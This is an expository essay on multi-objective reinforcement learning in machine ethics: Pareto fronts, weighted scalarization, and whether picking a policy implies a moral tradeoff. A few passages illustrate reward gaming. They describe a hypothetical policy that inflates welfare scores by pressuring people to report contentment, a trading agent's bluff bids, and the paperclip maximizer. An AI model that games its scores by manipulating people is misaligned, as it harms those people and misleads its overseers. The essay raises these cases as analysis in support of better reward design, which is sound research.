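# Can an ethical agent that keeps a Pareto front avoid weighing its moral objectives against each other?

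## Moral objectives, Pareto dominance and three meanings of "scalarize"

In multi-objective reinforcement learning, an artificial agent learns from several separate scores instead of a single one. The method has attracted researchers in machine ethics, who study how to make artificial agents behave in morally acceptable ways, because moral considerations also seem to come in more than one kind. One score might measure the welfare of the people the agent affects, and another its respect for their rights. A designer can then keep the Pareto front, which is the set of all ways of behaving that no alternative beats on one score without doing worse on another. Keeping the whole front leaves open how much welfare would make up for a given amount of damage to rights.

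People disagree about how long that question can stay open. Critics point out that an agent has to act, which means picking one option from the front, and that this pick is itself a tradeoff even if nobody wrote it down. Others take a third position, that somebody can choose well among options without having ranked them all. Part of the trouble is verbal, because "scalarize", the word for turning many scores into one, refers to several different operations in this literature. Telling them apart takes a little mathematics.

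### One reward and many

In reinforcement learning an agent learns by trial and error. It repeatedly observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and moves to a new state. A *policy* is a rule that fixes what the agent does in each state, possibly by assigning probabilities to several actions. The return is the sum of the rewards over time, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent searches for the policy with the highest expected return. The usual formal model is the Markov decision process, which consists of the states, the actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a distribution over starting states, the discount factor and the reward function. In this model each policy has a single expected return, so for any two policies, either one has a higher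 expected return or they tie.

Moral cases make the single number awkward. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, imagines a delivery robot that has to cross a narrow bridge. People walk about on the bridge, and the robot can knock them into the river. People who fall in will drown unless the robot rescues them. Now and then somebody on the bridge will stand between the robot and a drowning swimmer. With a single reward, an engineer has to settle beforehand how many points a rescue earns and how many a shove costs, and the robot then does whatever the arithmetic favours. (Dargasz's own design handles the clash differently: her robot learns moral rules and an order of priority among them.)

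A *multi-objective Markov decision process* changes one ingredient. The reward becomes a vector, a list with one number for each objective. On the bridge, a step might pay $(1, 0)$ for a rescue, $(0, -1)$ for a shove and $(1, -1)$ for a shove that makes a rescue possible, and nobody has yet had to say whether $(1, -1)$ is better or worse than $(0, 0)$. As Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, define it, the *value vector* of a policy $\pi$ is then the expected discounted sum of these lists:

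$$\mathbf{V}^{\pi}=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\mathbf{r}_1+\gamma\,\mathbf{r}_2+\gamma^2\,\mathbf{r}_3+\cdots\big]$$

Here $\mathbf{r}_1$ is the first list of rewards the agent receives, $\mathbf{r}_2$ the second, and so on. The $i$-th entry of the value vector, $V_i^{\pi}$, is the policy's expected score on objective $i$.

The designer decides what the entries stand for. Some writers use them for plural values. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has one reward function per human value, and $R_{v_i}(s,a)$ measures how well action $a$ in state $s$ accords with the value $v_i$. Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon, in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning*, suggest that each entry could encode a virtue. Other writers use each entry for the verdict of a different moral theory, such as utilitarianism or a theory of duties. *Reinforcement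 Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020), by Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman, concerns an agent that is unsure which theory is right and has some degree of belief in each. Most of the formal argument is the same either way, and "moral objective" will refer to both.

### Five policies and their front

Suppose an agent has five policies available and two moral objectives, with welfare as the first score and respect for rights as the second:

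$$A=(10,0),\quad B=(4,4),\quad C=(0,10),\quad D=(3,3),\quad E=(8,3)$$

One policy *Pareto-dominates* another if it scores at least as high on every objective and higher on at least one:

$$\pi \succ_P \pi' \iff V_i^{\pi}\ge V_i^{\pi'}\ \text{for every } i,\ \text{ and }\ V_j^{\pi}> V_j^{\pi'}\ \text{for some } j$$

B dominates D, since 4 is more than 3 on both counts. E dominates D as well: it ties on rights at 3 and wins on welfare, 8 to 3. No other pair works. In the order A, E, B, C, welfare falls (10, 8, 4, 0) while rights rise (0, 3, 4, 10), so whichever two of these four one compares, each has something the other lacks. The *Pareto front* is the set of policies that no available policy dominates,

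$$PF(\Pi)=\{\pi\in\Pi : \text{there is no } \pi'\in\Pi \text{ with } \mathbf{V}^{\pi'}\succ_P \mathbf{V}^{\pi}\},$$

where $\Pi$ is the set of available policies. Here the front is A, B, C and E. Throwing D away looks harmless, at least if the two scores capture everything that matters morally about the five policies. If D had some merit that neither score measured, dominance would miss it.

To go further than this, a designer needs a *utility function* (many authors call it a "scalarization function"), a function $u$ that takes a value vector and returns a single number. It is *increasing* if a higher score on any objective raises the result. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) uses increasing functions to explain where the front comes from. Somebody who knows only that $u$ is increasing can discard every policy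 off the front, because the policy that dominates it does better under any such $u$. They can't safely discard any policy on the front, because each one comes out best under some increasing $u$. Even B comes out best if $u$ is the smaller of the two scores plus a hundredth of their sum, which gives B 4.08, E 3.11, D 3.06, and A and C 0.1 each.

The most common utility function is a weighted sum. *Linear weights* multiply each objective by a fixed non-negative number and add the results:

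$$u_{\mathbf{w}}(\mathbf{V}^{\pi})=\sum_i w_i V_i^{\pi},\qquad w_i\ge 0,\qquad \sum_i w_i=1$$

(Conventions differ slightly. Roijers and colleagues require every weight to be positive, while Röpke (2026), in *Thinking in Trade-Offs*, allows zeros. A zero weight can let a dominated policy tie for first place: with all the weight on welfare, a policy worth $(10,-2)$ would do exactly as well as A.)

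With equal weights, E scores highest at 5.5, ahead of A and C at 5 each. If $w$ is the weight on welfare and $1-w$ the weight on rights, then A scores $10w$, C scores $10-10w$ and E scores $3+5w$. C is best when $w$ is below 7/15 (about 0.47), E is best between 7/15 and 0.6, and A is best above 0.6, with ties at the two boundaries. B scores 4 whatever the weights and never comes first, because the average of C and E, $(4, 6.5)$, dominates it.

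A *convex coverage set* is a set of policies that contains a best policy for every choice of linear weights. In the example it consists of A, C and E. Röpke's slightly different definition, the set of vectors that no mixture of other vectors dominates, gives the same three policies here. So a designer who is sure the right utility function is linear, but unsure of the weights, needs to keep these three policies. A designer who is sure only that the function is increasing needs to keep four.

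### Changing the units

Suppose we now measure respect for rights in units a third of the size, so that every rights score triples. The policies are the same, and so is the front, because dominance compares welfare only with welfare and rights only with rights. But equal weights now pick a different policy.

| Policy | Original vector | Equal weights | Vector with rights tripled | Equal weights | On the front? |
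|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0) | 5 | (10, 0) | 5 | yes |
| B | (4, 4) | 4 | (4, 12) | 8 | yes |
| C | (0, 10) | 5 | (0, 30) | **15** | yes |
| D | (3, 3) | 3 | (3, 9) | 6 | no |
| E | (8, 3) | **5.5** | (8, 9) | 8.5 | yes |

C wins by a wide margin, and a much smaller factor than three would have been enough. Any factor above 8/7 moves the choice from E to C, and any factor below 2/3 moves it to A. Equal weights on the tripled scores are equivalent to weights of 1/4 and 3/4 on the original ones. "Equal" therefore has no meaning until someone has fixed the units, and whoever fixes them has already decided how much a difference in rights counts against a difference in welfare.

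Rival moral theories make this harder because each has its own scale, or none. The obvious way for an uncertain agent to combine them is to maximize $\sum_i c_i W_i$, where $c_i$ is its degree of belief in theory $i$ and $W_i$ is that theory's score for the action. Ecoffet and Lehman object that if one theory's scores are measured in "utils" and another's in "micro-utils", the second gets more influence for no moral reason. Such a sum presupposes an *intertheoretic comparison*, a claim about how much a difference in value on one moral theory counts against a difference on another. Ecoffet and Lehman doubt that this comparison is possible between theories as far apart as utilitarianism and deontology (the ethics of duties and rules).

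Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, draw the same conclusion about composite rewards, and add that without a common scale the choice of a policy from the front "remains fundamentally underdetermined". Because the front doesn't rank its members against each other, a change of units can't alter it, but the front also can't determine which policy to choose.

### Averaging before or after

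All the vectors so far are averages over many runs. The return vector of one run is $\mathbf{G}=\sum_{k}\gamma^{k}\mathbf{r}_{k+1}$. When a policy's results depend on chance, a designer can either apply $u$ to the average of $\mathbf{G}$ or average $u(\mathbf{G})$ over the runs.

- *Scalarized expected returns* (SER) average the vector first and apply the utility function to the average: $u(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G}\mid\pi])$. Hayes and colleagues recommend this where what matters is how a policy does over many runs.
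- *Expected scalarized returns* (ESR) apply the utility function to each run first and average the results: $\mathbb{E}[u(\mathbf{G})\mid\pi]$. Their example is a patient who will go through a treatment only once.

If $u$ is linear the two always agree. If it isn't, they can favour different policies.

### Three things that "scalarize" can mean

Ghasemi and Crowley show how easily the word slides. They describe multi-objective learning as swapping the single reward for "a vector of objectives and a scalarization function", and almost in the same breath they recommend it for respecting several ethical concerns "without collapsing them into a single number". A scalarization function produces a single number, so at first sight the two remarks clash. They are compatible if one concerns how somebody selects a policy and the other concerns what the agent learns from. The critics of fronts usually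 have yet another thing in mind. To scalarize can mean:

1. to train the agent on one number, so that the learning process only ever receives a combined reward;
2. to select the policy by one number, so that somebody applies an explicit formula to the value vectors and takes the highest result;
3. to act in a way that an observer could afterwards describe as if one number had been maximized.

An agent can avoid one of these without avoiding the others. Roijers and colleagues describe a multi-objective agent as going through learning, selection and execution phases, which helps to distinguish the three meanings. Training on one number belongs to the learning phase, and selecting by one number to the selection phase. The as-if description belongs to no phase, because it is a claim about the final choice and could be true of a designer who never wrote down a formula.

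In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) argue against training on a single number. They were answering Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, who had proposed that maximizing a single-valued reward is enough to produce all the abilities of intelligence. The agents that Vamplew and colleagues favour learn from vectors but still maximize a utility, so the paper doesn't reject scalarizing as such, though its title might suggest that it does. One advantage they claim for vectors is that such agents can "directly optimise any desired measure of utility".

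A formula that works for selecting a policy sometimes doesn't work for training one. Deschamps and colleagues describe an autonomous delivery truck with two large clients. It earns $(1,0)$ for a delivery to the first and $(0,1)$ for a delivery to the second, and its owner, who can't neglect either client, wants to maximize the smaller of the two totals. One delivery to each client gives $(1,1)$ and a utility of 1. But if an engineer applied the same formula to each delivery separately, every delivery would score 0, so the scores would add up to 0 rather than 1 and the truck would have nothing to learn from. Including a record of past deliveries in the truck's state would fix this, but Roijers and colleagues warn that such fixes can increase the number of states until the problem becomes intractable. Linear weights avoid the problem because a weighted sum of totals equals the total of the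 weighted sums.

Training can also use a single reward when the final choice does not. A laboratory can train many policies, each on an ordinary single reward, pool the results and let people choose among them without a formula. Röpke's method for learning a front is close to this. It breaks the multi-objective problem into a series of single-objective ones that existing algorithms can solve, and it doesn't require anyone to use a number to choose among the results.

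Two public transport examples from Roijers and colleagues show the difference at the selection phase. In one, a planner wants to cut travel times and pollution. Economists can put a price on both, but the price of pollution credits changes from day to day, so the planner computes a set of policies ahead of time and then picks the one that is best at today's price. The learning phase needed no fixed tradeoff, but the planner still selects by a single number. In the other example, the faster system requires a new train line that would block a beautiful view. Nobody can say what the view is worth, and the decision falls to a committee whose members want different things. They look over the alternatives and pick one without using a formula.

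Roijers and colleagues hold that the committee has scalarized. They say the use of a scalarization function "may be implicit and hidden", perhaps somewhere in the user's thinking, but it still happens. Hayes and colleagues likewise write that in such cases the utility function stays implicit in the decision. Roijers and colleagues call their claim a premise of their approach, and Röpke calls a similar one a minimal assumption, so neither presents it as a finding about committees.

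Any single pick can be described as if the committee had maximized a utility function, by giving the chosen policy a 1 and the rest a 0. If the policy is on the front, an increasing function also works. Over several picks, the description can turn out to be false. If the committee takes E from the full list and later takes B when only B and E are on offer, no fixed utility function fits both picks unless it scores B and E exactly equal. Even when every pick maximizes some score, there may be no single score that fits them all. Hayes and colleagues mention governments that inherit a long programme of military purchases and bring new priorities to it. If one government's weights lead to C and its successor's lead to A, each has applied a formula, but no single set of linear weights makes both C and A best.

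The as-if description can also fail for an agent with a complete ranking. Vamplew and colleagues give the example of a lexicographic ordering, which ranks by one objective first and consults another only to break ties. They note that no scalar value can represent it, which is correct when the scores can vary continuously but not for a short list. Ranked by rights first and welfare second, the five policies come out as C, B, E, D, A, and assigning them the numbers 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 reproduces that order.

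## The case for keeping the whole front

Defenders of fronts object to how early the choice of policy usually happens and to who makes it, though few deny that somebody must eventually choose. A designer who trains an agent on one combined reward fixes the exchange rate between moral objectives before anybody knows what the agent could achieve. The position starts from a fairly modest observation in *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem*, where Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues (2018) examined proposed ethical, legal and safety-based frameworks for constraining AI. They found that all of them require decisions to consider several factors that may conflict, and showed that utility functions can represent these frameworks.

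### The dispute over "Reward is enough"

In "Reward is enough", Silver and his coauthors argued that a scalar reward "can represent weighted combinations of objectives", and they treated multi-objective learning as a specialised case that a general solution would cover. Vamplew and colleagues reply that the multi-objective case is the more general one. A scalar reward is a vector with one entry, so a method that handles vectors of any length also handles scalar rewards, but the reverse isn't automatically true.

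They are right about which class contains the other, but that doesn't mean a designer always needs vectors. If the designer already knows the utility function, and it applies to each run separately (the ESR case), the fix for the delivery truck works here too. The agent's state includes a record of past rewards, and the designer gives a single reward, $u(\mathbf{G})$, when the run ends. Learning may be slow, but that reward fully captures the tradeoff. Vectors are hardest to replace when nobody knows the utility function yet, or when it may change.

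As part of their reply, Vamplew and colleagues point out that an animal has to satisfy hunger, thirst and the need to avoid pain, and that a region at the front of the brain seems to compare these needs on something like a common scale. But the weight of each need changes with circumstances, since a hungry animal values food more. This is decent evidence against fixed weights but weaker evidence against scalarizing, because an animal whose weights change from hour to hour could still be acting on a single number each time.

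### No common unit needed

The front of the five policies can stay the same under much more drastic changes than tripling the rights scores. Squaring those scores gives A 0, B 16, C 100, and D and E 9 each, and D is still the only dominated policy. Even replacing the scores with the policies' ranks on rights would leave the front unchanged, because dominance depends only on which of two scores is higher, not by how much.

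A Pareto front can accommodate moral theories that rank acts without measuring how much better or worse they are. A theory of duties may rank breaking a promise as worse than being curt without specifying how many times worse. To combine that theory with welfare in a weighted sum, an agent would need a numerical score from the theory and a rate for converting the score into welfare. It can find the Pareto front without either, provided the theory can rank the policies.

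But the scores in a value vector are averages over many runs, and a ranking alone can't be averaged. If a policy leads to a grave violation in one run out of a hundred and petty ones in the rest, somebody has to decide how many petty violations add up to a grave one. So keeping the front removes the problem of units between objectives but not within each one. One remedy is to divide morality more finely. Ghasemi and Crowley propose a separate reward component for each virtue or moral value, which leaves less to weigh within each component but makes the front larger.

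A designer who relies on this argument avoids training the agent on a single number that combines its objectives, and can discard D without a formula. The argument doesn't help with the last step, choosing one policy from the four.

### What is possible and what people want

A hydroelectric plant that generates more electricity raises the risk of flooding downstream and leaves farmers short of irrigation water. Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé (2022), in *Pareto Conditioned Networks*, use this example to show the problem with having an expert combine the objectives into one metric. The plant's managers see only one solution, can't tell which other compromises were available, and have to trust that the expert guessed their priorities correctly. A learned front stays the same when preferences change, because it "does not depend on the preferences of the decision maker". It contains facts about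 the plant, and preferences are applied only when somebody reviews the options.

Vamplew and colleagues use the same separation to argue that people other than a self-driving car's engineers should decide how much travel time to give up for pedestrian safety. The engineers are most likely neither ethicists nor lawyers, and they may not bear the responsibility once the car is on the road. The people who decide need a clear account of the available tradeoffs. In the five-policy example, an engineer could give A, B, C and E to a city council without having any opinion about rights. If she had trained the agent with equal weights, the council would have received only E, and might never have discussed whether E's score of 3 for respect for rights was good enough.

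The separation is less clean than Reymond and colleagues suggest, because a front depends on which objectives someone lists and how they measure each one. Vamplew and colleagues include harm to animals among the things a car should minimize. An engineer who leaves it out has made a moral decision that nobody can see from the front. She does avoid combining the objectives she lists into a single number, either to train the agent or to select from the front. That selection passes to the council, which may still use a formula.

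### Preferences that are unknown or will change

Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning: A Tool for Pluralistic Alignment*, argue that an agent should learn a set of policies when the utility function is unknown, may change, or can't be written down. The choice among those policies is then made at run time. If the agent gets a new user, or its current user changes their mind, it can switch at once to a policy it already has. In the running example, an owner who cares mostly about welfare picks A, and her successor, who cares mostly about rights, picks C. An agent trained only on the first owner's weights would have to learn a new policy for the second.

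Harland and colleagues built a system that shows how this can work without anybody stating a preference. The agent learns a Pareto set of policies, starts executing one of them, and observes how a human user reacts after each action. If the user seems displeased, the agent apologises and revises its model of what the user wants. Because it has already learned the alternatives, it can then switch to another policy that fits the revised model, and it can keep switching as the user reacts.

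Where many people have a stake, the set can be put to a consultation or a vote. According to the 2024 paper, this is sometimes preferable to a utility function written in advance for everybody, which might represent the average preference and neglect minorities. The paper also notes that voting takes time and has well-studied defects.

In their reply to Silver and his coauthors, Vamplew and colleagues describe a cycle of review and adjustment with three levels of repair. If people dislike the tradeoff, they select another policy without retraining. If the agent's estimates of its scores were wrong, it needs more training. If somebody notices a missing moral objective, the system itself has to change. A front makes only the first repair easy. As an example of a new objective, Deschamps and colleagues describe a car trained for speed, cost and comfort in a society that has begun to care about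 cars' environmental impact. They knew of no work that had formulated a reward vector of variable size.

Keeping the whole front avoids "scalarizing" in the first of the three senses, at least in the form of training on one fixed combination of objectives. It is compatible with the second sense, since Harland's agent needs some way to match policies to its model of the user, and that could well be a formula. Keeping the front allows that formula to change after training.

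### The price of a moral gain

Somebody who holds the whole front can read off what each improvement would cost. Starting from A and moving towards more respect for rights:

| Move | Welfare given up | Rights gained | Welfare per point of rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to E | 2 | 3 | 0.67 |
| E to B | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| B to C | 4 | 6 | 0.67 |

The first three points of rights require giving up little elsewhere, but the fourth requires giving up a lot. A committee might well stop at E for that reason, or it might decide that 4 is the lowest rights score it can defend in public and accept the loss. The last column depends on the units, but people can understand the two middle columns without ever having agreed on an exchange rate between the objectives. The table shows what has to be given up for each gain in rights, but it doesn't imply that any of these gains is worth the loss.

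Vamplew and colleagues make a similar point about explanations after something has gone wrong. An agent with one reward can report the situation it perceived and that its action maximized the reward, while one that keeps its objectives separate can report which objective lost out, by how much, and what would have happened under a different tradeoff. Only the last of these requires a front. The other two require only the value vector of the policy that ran.

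In an example from the same authors, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory. The control system recognises an animal, but it has never had to choose between animal safety, human safety, damage to products and production. If it keeps track of its uncertainty about what people want, it can hand the decision to a human or shut down safely. If the bird flies straight into the production line, there may be no time for either, and the system has to act and report afterwards. The example is a good argument for separate objectives, because a single reward would already have given the parrot's safety a weight, perhaps zero, without anyone noticing. It also shows the limits of deferring to people, since some tradeoffs come up too quickly for anyone to review the options.

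All of this is compatible with selecting by a formula, and a committee that uses weights can still publish the table. This is an argument against training on a combined number when the designer discards the separate scores.

### Tradeoffs hidden inside a reward

"Reward is enough" contains a thought experiment about an agent that earns a point for each round pebble it collects. To collect more, it might learn to understand tides, persuade people to help, or found a corporation. Silver and his coauthors use this to illustrate how general intelligence could grow from a simple reward. The example reminded Vamplew and colleagues of the paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical superintelligence that uses up the world's resources to make paperclips. They worry that a designer who combines everything into one number will make mistakes, and that an agent will exploit them. In a more ordinary example they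 give, software that trades a household's solar power could earn more by submitting bluff bids, and a reward based on cost alone would encourage this. They conclude that predictable reward design "is better achieved using multi-objective methods".

Suppose the agent discovers a sixth policy F, which inflates the welfare score by pressuring people into reporting that they are content, and scores $(20, 0)$. F dominates A, so the honest high-welfare policy drops off the front, but E stays on it. Under equal weights, F scores 10 and wins easily. F is best for every weight on welfare above 1/3, C is best below that, and E no longer wins under any weights. A designer working with weighted sums would probably deploy F. Somebody reviewing the front would see that F has a very high welfare score but no respect for rights, which ought to make them suspicious, and they could still choose E.

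Keeping the scores separate makes a bad tradeoff easier to see, but only if the second score is sound and someone examines the front. If the agent finds a trick that inflates both scores and reaches $(20, 12)$, that policy dominates all the others and is the only one left on the front.

Ghasemi and Crowley also worry about gaming and suggest setting minimum thresholds on the virtue scores. A floor of 3 on rights would remove both F and A. Setting that floor requires choosing a minimum rights score, but not an exchange rate between rights and welfare. Their wider proposal treats virtues as habits that should persist when incentives or partners change. Agents would learn these habits partly by watching imperfect but well-meaning models. A layered controller would then choose between policies. Its first layer blocks actions that violate non-negotiable constraints, and a second layer, the "context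 router", selects either a virtue-oriented policy or a utilitarian one.

Two things in the proposal sit awkwardly with keeping a front. One is that an agent that can move from C to A whenever its owner changes is conveniently steerable, but it would be odd to count respect for rights among its stable habits. The other is a method they recommend for instilling virtue, called affinity-based reinforcement learning, which trains the agent to maximize

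$$\mathcal{J}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{R}]-\lambda\,\mathcal{L}$$

Here $\theta$ is the policy's parameters, $\mathcal{R}$ is the reward, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the policy's behaviour departs from a virtuous template, and $\lambda$ is a constant set by the designer. The policy is therefore trained on one number, and $\lambda$ is the exchange rate between completing the task and behaving well. Ghasemi and Crowley call it a dial that modulates that tradeoff. They also ask whether ethical guidance can avoid being reduced to a single scalar, and suggest that if it can't, the structure of standard reinforcement learning may be at fault.

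### What systems called "Pareto" keep

The arguments so far assume an ideal case in which the complete front is available to inspect. Many working systems keep a smaller set. A common design is a neural network that takes a vector of weights as an extra input. The weights vary at random during training, and afterwards the network should behave well for any weights it receives. Such a network recovers a convex coverage set. Deschamps and colleagues remark that some of the papers on these networks use "Pareto coverage set" and "convex coverage set" interchangeably, although the methods can only retrieve the convex kind. With the five policies, a user could try every weight vector and never get B.

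Language models steered among several objectives mostly follow the same pattern. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, present a system called MAESTRO, whose stated aim is to let one model provide any point of the Pareto front between objectives such as harmlessness, helpfulness and humour. At run time three things happen:

1. The user chooses a percentage for each objective, with a total of 100.
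2. The percentages go in front of the user's question as plain text, for example "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", together with a standing description of the objectives and an instruction to follow the weights.
3. The model, which has the same parameters for every user, writes an answer.

During training, the algorithm repeatedly draws a set of weights, puts them in the prompt and has the model answer. A separate reward function scores the answer on each objective. The algorithm multiplies each score by its weight, adds the results, and adjusts the model to make answers with a high total more likely. MAESTRO's novelty is an adversary that keeps shifting the draw towards the weights on which the model currently performs worst.

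When Lee and colleagues drew training weights from a fixed distribution concentrated around equal shares, the model covered the tradeoff between harmlessness and helpfulness well enough, but the front between humour and helpfulness collapsed. Drawing more often from the extremes restored that front. So the tradeoffs users can get depend on which weights the designers trained on, even when the prompt accepts any percentages.

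MAESTRO scalarizes in all three senses. Each training step uses one number, the user selects by weights, and an observer could describe a well-trained model as maximizing the weighted sum. Only the way the number is computed varies. That serves the argument from changing preferences very well, because the user can set a new tradeoff by editing one sentence. It doesn't help the argument about units, since what "80% harmless" means depends on the scales of the reward functions. The user also gets only one answer, and would have to ask again with other percentages to find out what she gave up. Lee and colleagues illustrate the prompt with a question about how to make a bomb, and the person asking that should not set the weight on harmlessness. A company that deploys the model would presumably have to fix the percentage itself.

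Other recent systems need much the same input. *Preference Orchestrator* (2025) describes test-time adaptation as conditioning a model's answer on the prompt and on user-specified weights. *MATO* (2026) applies the weights while the model is writing, by representing each preference separately and blending the resulting scores for the next word. Its front between helpfulness and humour consists of six settings, produced by moving one weight from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.2. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) finds that steerable methods typically rely on fixed linear weights, which can miss part of the front.

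With the networks of Reymond and colleagues, the user supplies target scores instead of weights. After each training run, their algorithm labels every step with the scores the agent went on to collect and the number of steps that remained. The network then learns, as a classification task, to predict which action led to the desired scores from a given state in a given number of steps. At run time, the user states a target, say $(4, 4)$, and a number of steps. If training has discovered B, the user gets B, even though no linear weights would have selected it. The user has to know that $(4, 4)$ is available, so with this method they need to look at the front first.

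Ordinary chatbot users may not want to state any preferences. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) observes that "users seldom articulate explicit weights" and proposes approximating the front beforehand and then answering without asking for a preference vector. Something other than the user's stated weights then has to determine which point on the front is used.

He and Maghsudi (2025), in *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, go further and keep no front. Their algorithm sets the weights itself at each update, so that the combined training signal is as close to zero as possible. This draws on a known result that if even the smallest weighted combination of the objectives' gradients (the directions in which each objective improves) isn't zero, a step along it improves every objective at once. He and Maghsudi use a substitute that takes less computation,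 based on estimates of how much better than usual an answer is on each objective. If the estimates are 3 for one objective and 1 for another, no weighted average gets closer to zero than 1, so all the weight goes to the second. Training converges to a "Pareto stationary" point, where no small change to the model would improve all the objectives together. Models on the front meet this condition, but other models can too. The result is a single model, and the update rule sets its tradeoff without the designer or the user ever stating one.

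## The case that every act applies a tradeoff

In He and Maghsudi's method nobody states a tradeoff, and the finished model has one all the same. Critics of fronts think the same is true of every agent that acts. Ghasemi and Crowley may be right that the front leaves the choice of a policy underdetermined, but one policy ends up running, so something must have settled the matter. Set out as numbered premises, the argument is:

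1. An agent runs one policy at a time.
2. If two policies on a front have different value vectors, each scores higher than the other on some objective.
3. An agent that runs one of them therefore gets more on one objective, and less on another, than it would have got from the alternative.
4. To take such a gain at the price of such a loss is to make a tradeoff.
5. So an agent that runs a policy from a front with several different value vectors makes a tradeoff.

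An agent that runs E makes three exchanges at once. Compared with A, it gives up 2 points of welfare for 3 of rights. Compared with B, it gives up 1 point of rights for 4 of welfare, and compared with C, 7 points of rights for 8 of welfare.

Randomizing or alternating between policies doesn't avoid the tradeoff. Tossing a coin between A and E before each run produces $(9, 1.5)$ on average, which is another value vector with its own gains and losses. Running A this year and C the next doesn't help either. In the broadest sense defined by Roijers and colleagues, a policy can depend on everything the agent knows, including the date, so the plan to switch is itself a single policy.

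The argument's weak spot is the word "tradeoff", which can mean that the agent's behaviour produces more of one thing and less of another, or that somebody judged the exchange worth making. The premises support only the first meaning. Even if nobody judged the exchange worth making, a program that always loads the first file in a folder exchanges rights for welfare, just as a council does after debating the question.

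### Waiting and asking a human

An agent that stops to ask when it is unsure how to trade off its objectives is still following a policy, because a policy fixes what the agent does in every state, and that policy has a value vector. Suppose the delivery robot is on the narrow bridge, with a swimmer in the water and a pedestrian in the way. If it calls an operator who answers too late, it scores $(0,0)$, with no rescue and no shove, the same as if it had ignored the swimmer.

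The two scores can also make asking look worse than it is. Suppose the agent asks a council which policy to run, the delay lowers welfare by 1 point, and the council is equally likely to answer A or E. Asking then scores $(8, 1.5)$ on average. E dominates that, so a designer who kept only the front would discard the policy of asking. Anyone who still thinks the agent ought to ask must believe that something besides the two scores matters, such as who gets to decide. The designer could add a third score for that, which might return asking to the front, but then somebody has to decide how much welfare to give up for a consultation.

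So the argument still applies when the agent asks. But asking can leave the agent with a small tradeoff (a point of welfare for a delay) and pass the large one to the council.

### What choosing E reveals

Suppose an observer sees the agent run E and knows that all five policies were available. If whoever chose E used linear weights, with $w$ on welfare and $1-w$ on rights, then E must have scored at least as high as every alternative. That gives E's familiar range, with C and A setting its two ends:

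$$\text{against C:}\quad 8w+3(1-w)\ \ge\ 10(1-w)\ \Rightarrow\ 15w\ge 7\ \Rightarrow\ w\ge \tfrac{7}{15}\approx 0.47$$

$$\text{against A:}\quad 8w+3(1-w)\ \ge\ 10w\ \Rightarrow\ 3\ge 5w\ \Rightarrow\ w\le 0.6$$

B only requires $w$ to be at least 1/5, and D doesn't restrict it. The chooser must have counted a point of welfare as worth from 7/8 to 1.5 points of rights.

A single choice therefore reveals a range, and its width depends on the other policies available. If C had not been available, the lower bound would have been 1/5. If there had been another policy worth $(9,2)$, the upper bound would have been 1/2. On a front with many closely spaced policies, one choice could reveal the weights quite precisely, if the chooser really used weights and knew about all the alternatives.

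If the agent had run B, no linear weights would fit its choice. Roijers and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which the owner of some mining equipment can send it to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a site with smaller amounts of both. No linear weights favour the mixed site, but the owner prefers it, perhaps because it partly satisfies clients with different interests. Roijers and colleagues conclude that the owner must be using a nonlinear scalarization function, "implicitly or explicitly".

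The owner's preference shows only that the owner isn't maximizing a weighted sum of the two quantities. Inferring a nonlinear function from this assumes that the owner maximizes some function, but the owner might have followed a rule that uses no fixed weights. The owner might also have chosen badly. Deschamps and colleagues point to research, notably in economics, on the gap between people's actual preferences and the ones their choices suggest.

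### A utility function for every point on the front

The assumption that there is some function looks harmless because one can always be found. The smaller score plus a hundredth of the sum was enough to select B, and a function built from B's own scores shows why this always works:

$$u(\mathbf v)=\min(v_1-4,\ v_2-4)+0.1\,\big[(v_1-4)+(v_2-4)\big]$$

where $v_1$ is welfare and $v_2$ is rights. The function compares each policy with B, and what counts most is the objective on which the policy does worse by that comparison.

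| Policy | Difference from B | Smaller difference | 0.1 × sum of differences | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (6, −4) | −4 | 0.2 | −3.8 |
| B | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| C | (−4, 6) | −4 | 0.2 | −3.8 |
| D | (−1, −1) | −1 | −0.2 | −1.2 |
| E | (4, −1) | −1 | 0.3 | −0.7 |

The function is increasing, because a higher score on either objective raises the sum and never lowers the minimum. The same construction works for any policy $\mathbf p$ on the front of a finite set. Replacing the 4s with $\mathbf p$'s scores gives $\mathbf p$ a total of 0. Every policy with a different vector scores lower than $\mathbf p$ on at least one objective, since otherwise it would dominate $\mathbf p$, so its minimum is negative. Its sum may be positive, but a finite set has a smallest shortfall and a largest sum, so a small enough multiplier on the sum keeps every total below 0. For B, any multiplier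 under 1/3 works.

Roijers and colleagues describe a close relative, the Tchebycheff function, which penalizes a policy mainly for its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point. They cite a proof by Perny and Weng that every policy on the front is best under this function for some weights. With $(10,10)$ as the ideal point, equal weights select B, and weights of 0.7 on welfare and 0.3 on rights select E. (Adding the scores with equal weights selected E, so even a full statement of the weights doesn't fix the tradeoff until someone has also chosen the formula.)

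The claim that an agent maximizes some increasing utility rules out only dominated policies such as D, which no increasing function makes best. For a policy on the front, the claim is true however the policy was chosen. A council might vote for B, a designer might program the agent to take the policy whose lower score is highest, or the software might load the second file in alphabetical order, which happens to be B. The function in the table fits all three cases equally well, though only the designer used a formula, and it was a different one.

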